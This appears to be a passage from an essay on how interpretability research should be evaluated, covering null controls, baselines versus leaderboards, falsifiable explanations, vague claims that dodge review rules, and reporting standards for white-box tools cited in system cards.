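Some research doesn't address a specific task, so it has no baseline to beat. Orgad and colleagues accept that such exploratory work matters and give examples of its later uses. In 2021 Geva and colleagues suggested that certain layers of a language model work like a memory that matches patterns to stored information. They had no application to test, but other researchers later built on the idea to edit facts inside models. A conference that required every interpretability paper to beat prompting might have rejected their paper.

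Most of the rules should apply only when researchers claim that a method is useful or better than another. Researchers who only describe an interesting pattern would not have to compare it with prompting. They should still run a null control, because reporting a pattern inside a trained model implies that training produced it.

A deeper objection is that leaderboards suit engineering but not understanding. Someone building an image classifier can trust a high score because it is measured against known correct labels. No score shows that a researcher understands a network, so researchers who chase one may fool themselves. When researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to an old microprocessor whose design is completely known, the results looked plausible but missed how the chip works.

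The objection applies to rankings but not to required comparisons. SAEBench does not combine its measures into one score, because different users need different things and the weights would be arbitrary. In the first track of the MIB contest, the best method depended on which of the two scores the organisers used. Comparisons with a random circuit or a copy of the model with random weights might stop researchers from fooling themselves, and they don't require a leaderboard.

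Claims about understanding also need a test that no baseline can supply. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations must make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. They imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all the doctors were men and all the men were doctors. One of its neurons makes it choose masculine words in Spanish. This would show that the model is biased only if the neuron responds to doctors rather than to men, and researchers can't tell which from similar texts. They can find out by testing sentences about female doctors and about men with other jobs. If the neuron responds to the men and not to the female doctors, the bias explanation is wrong, however well it fit the original texts.

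Authors could get around a rule that depends on claims by making their claims vague. Orgad and colleagues mention papers that suggest only that their findings "could inform safety research". Such wording could let authors avoid the required comparisons and still leave readers thinking that the method is useful. Some authors might even drop comparisons they would otherwise have included, so that the rule no longer applied to them. Conferences could reduce this by asking authors to state their main claim in one sentence when they submit. Reviewers would check that the abstract and introduction make no stronger claim, and readers would see the sentence at the top of the paper.

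The rule should also cover documents that don't go through peer review. When a company cites a white-box tool in a system card as evidence that a model is safe to release, it is claiming that the tool is useful, and people will rely on that claim. The card should report what the auditors found without the tool, how much time they had, and whether the tool has ever detected the behaviour it is meant to find in a model known to have it.
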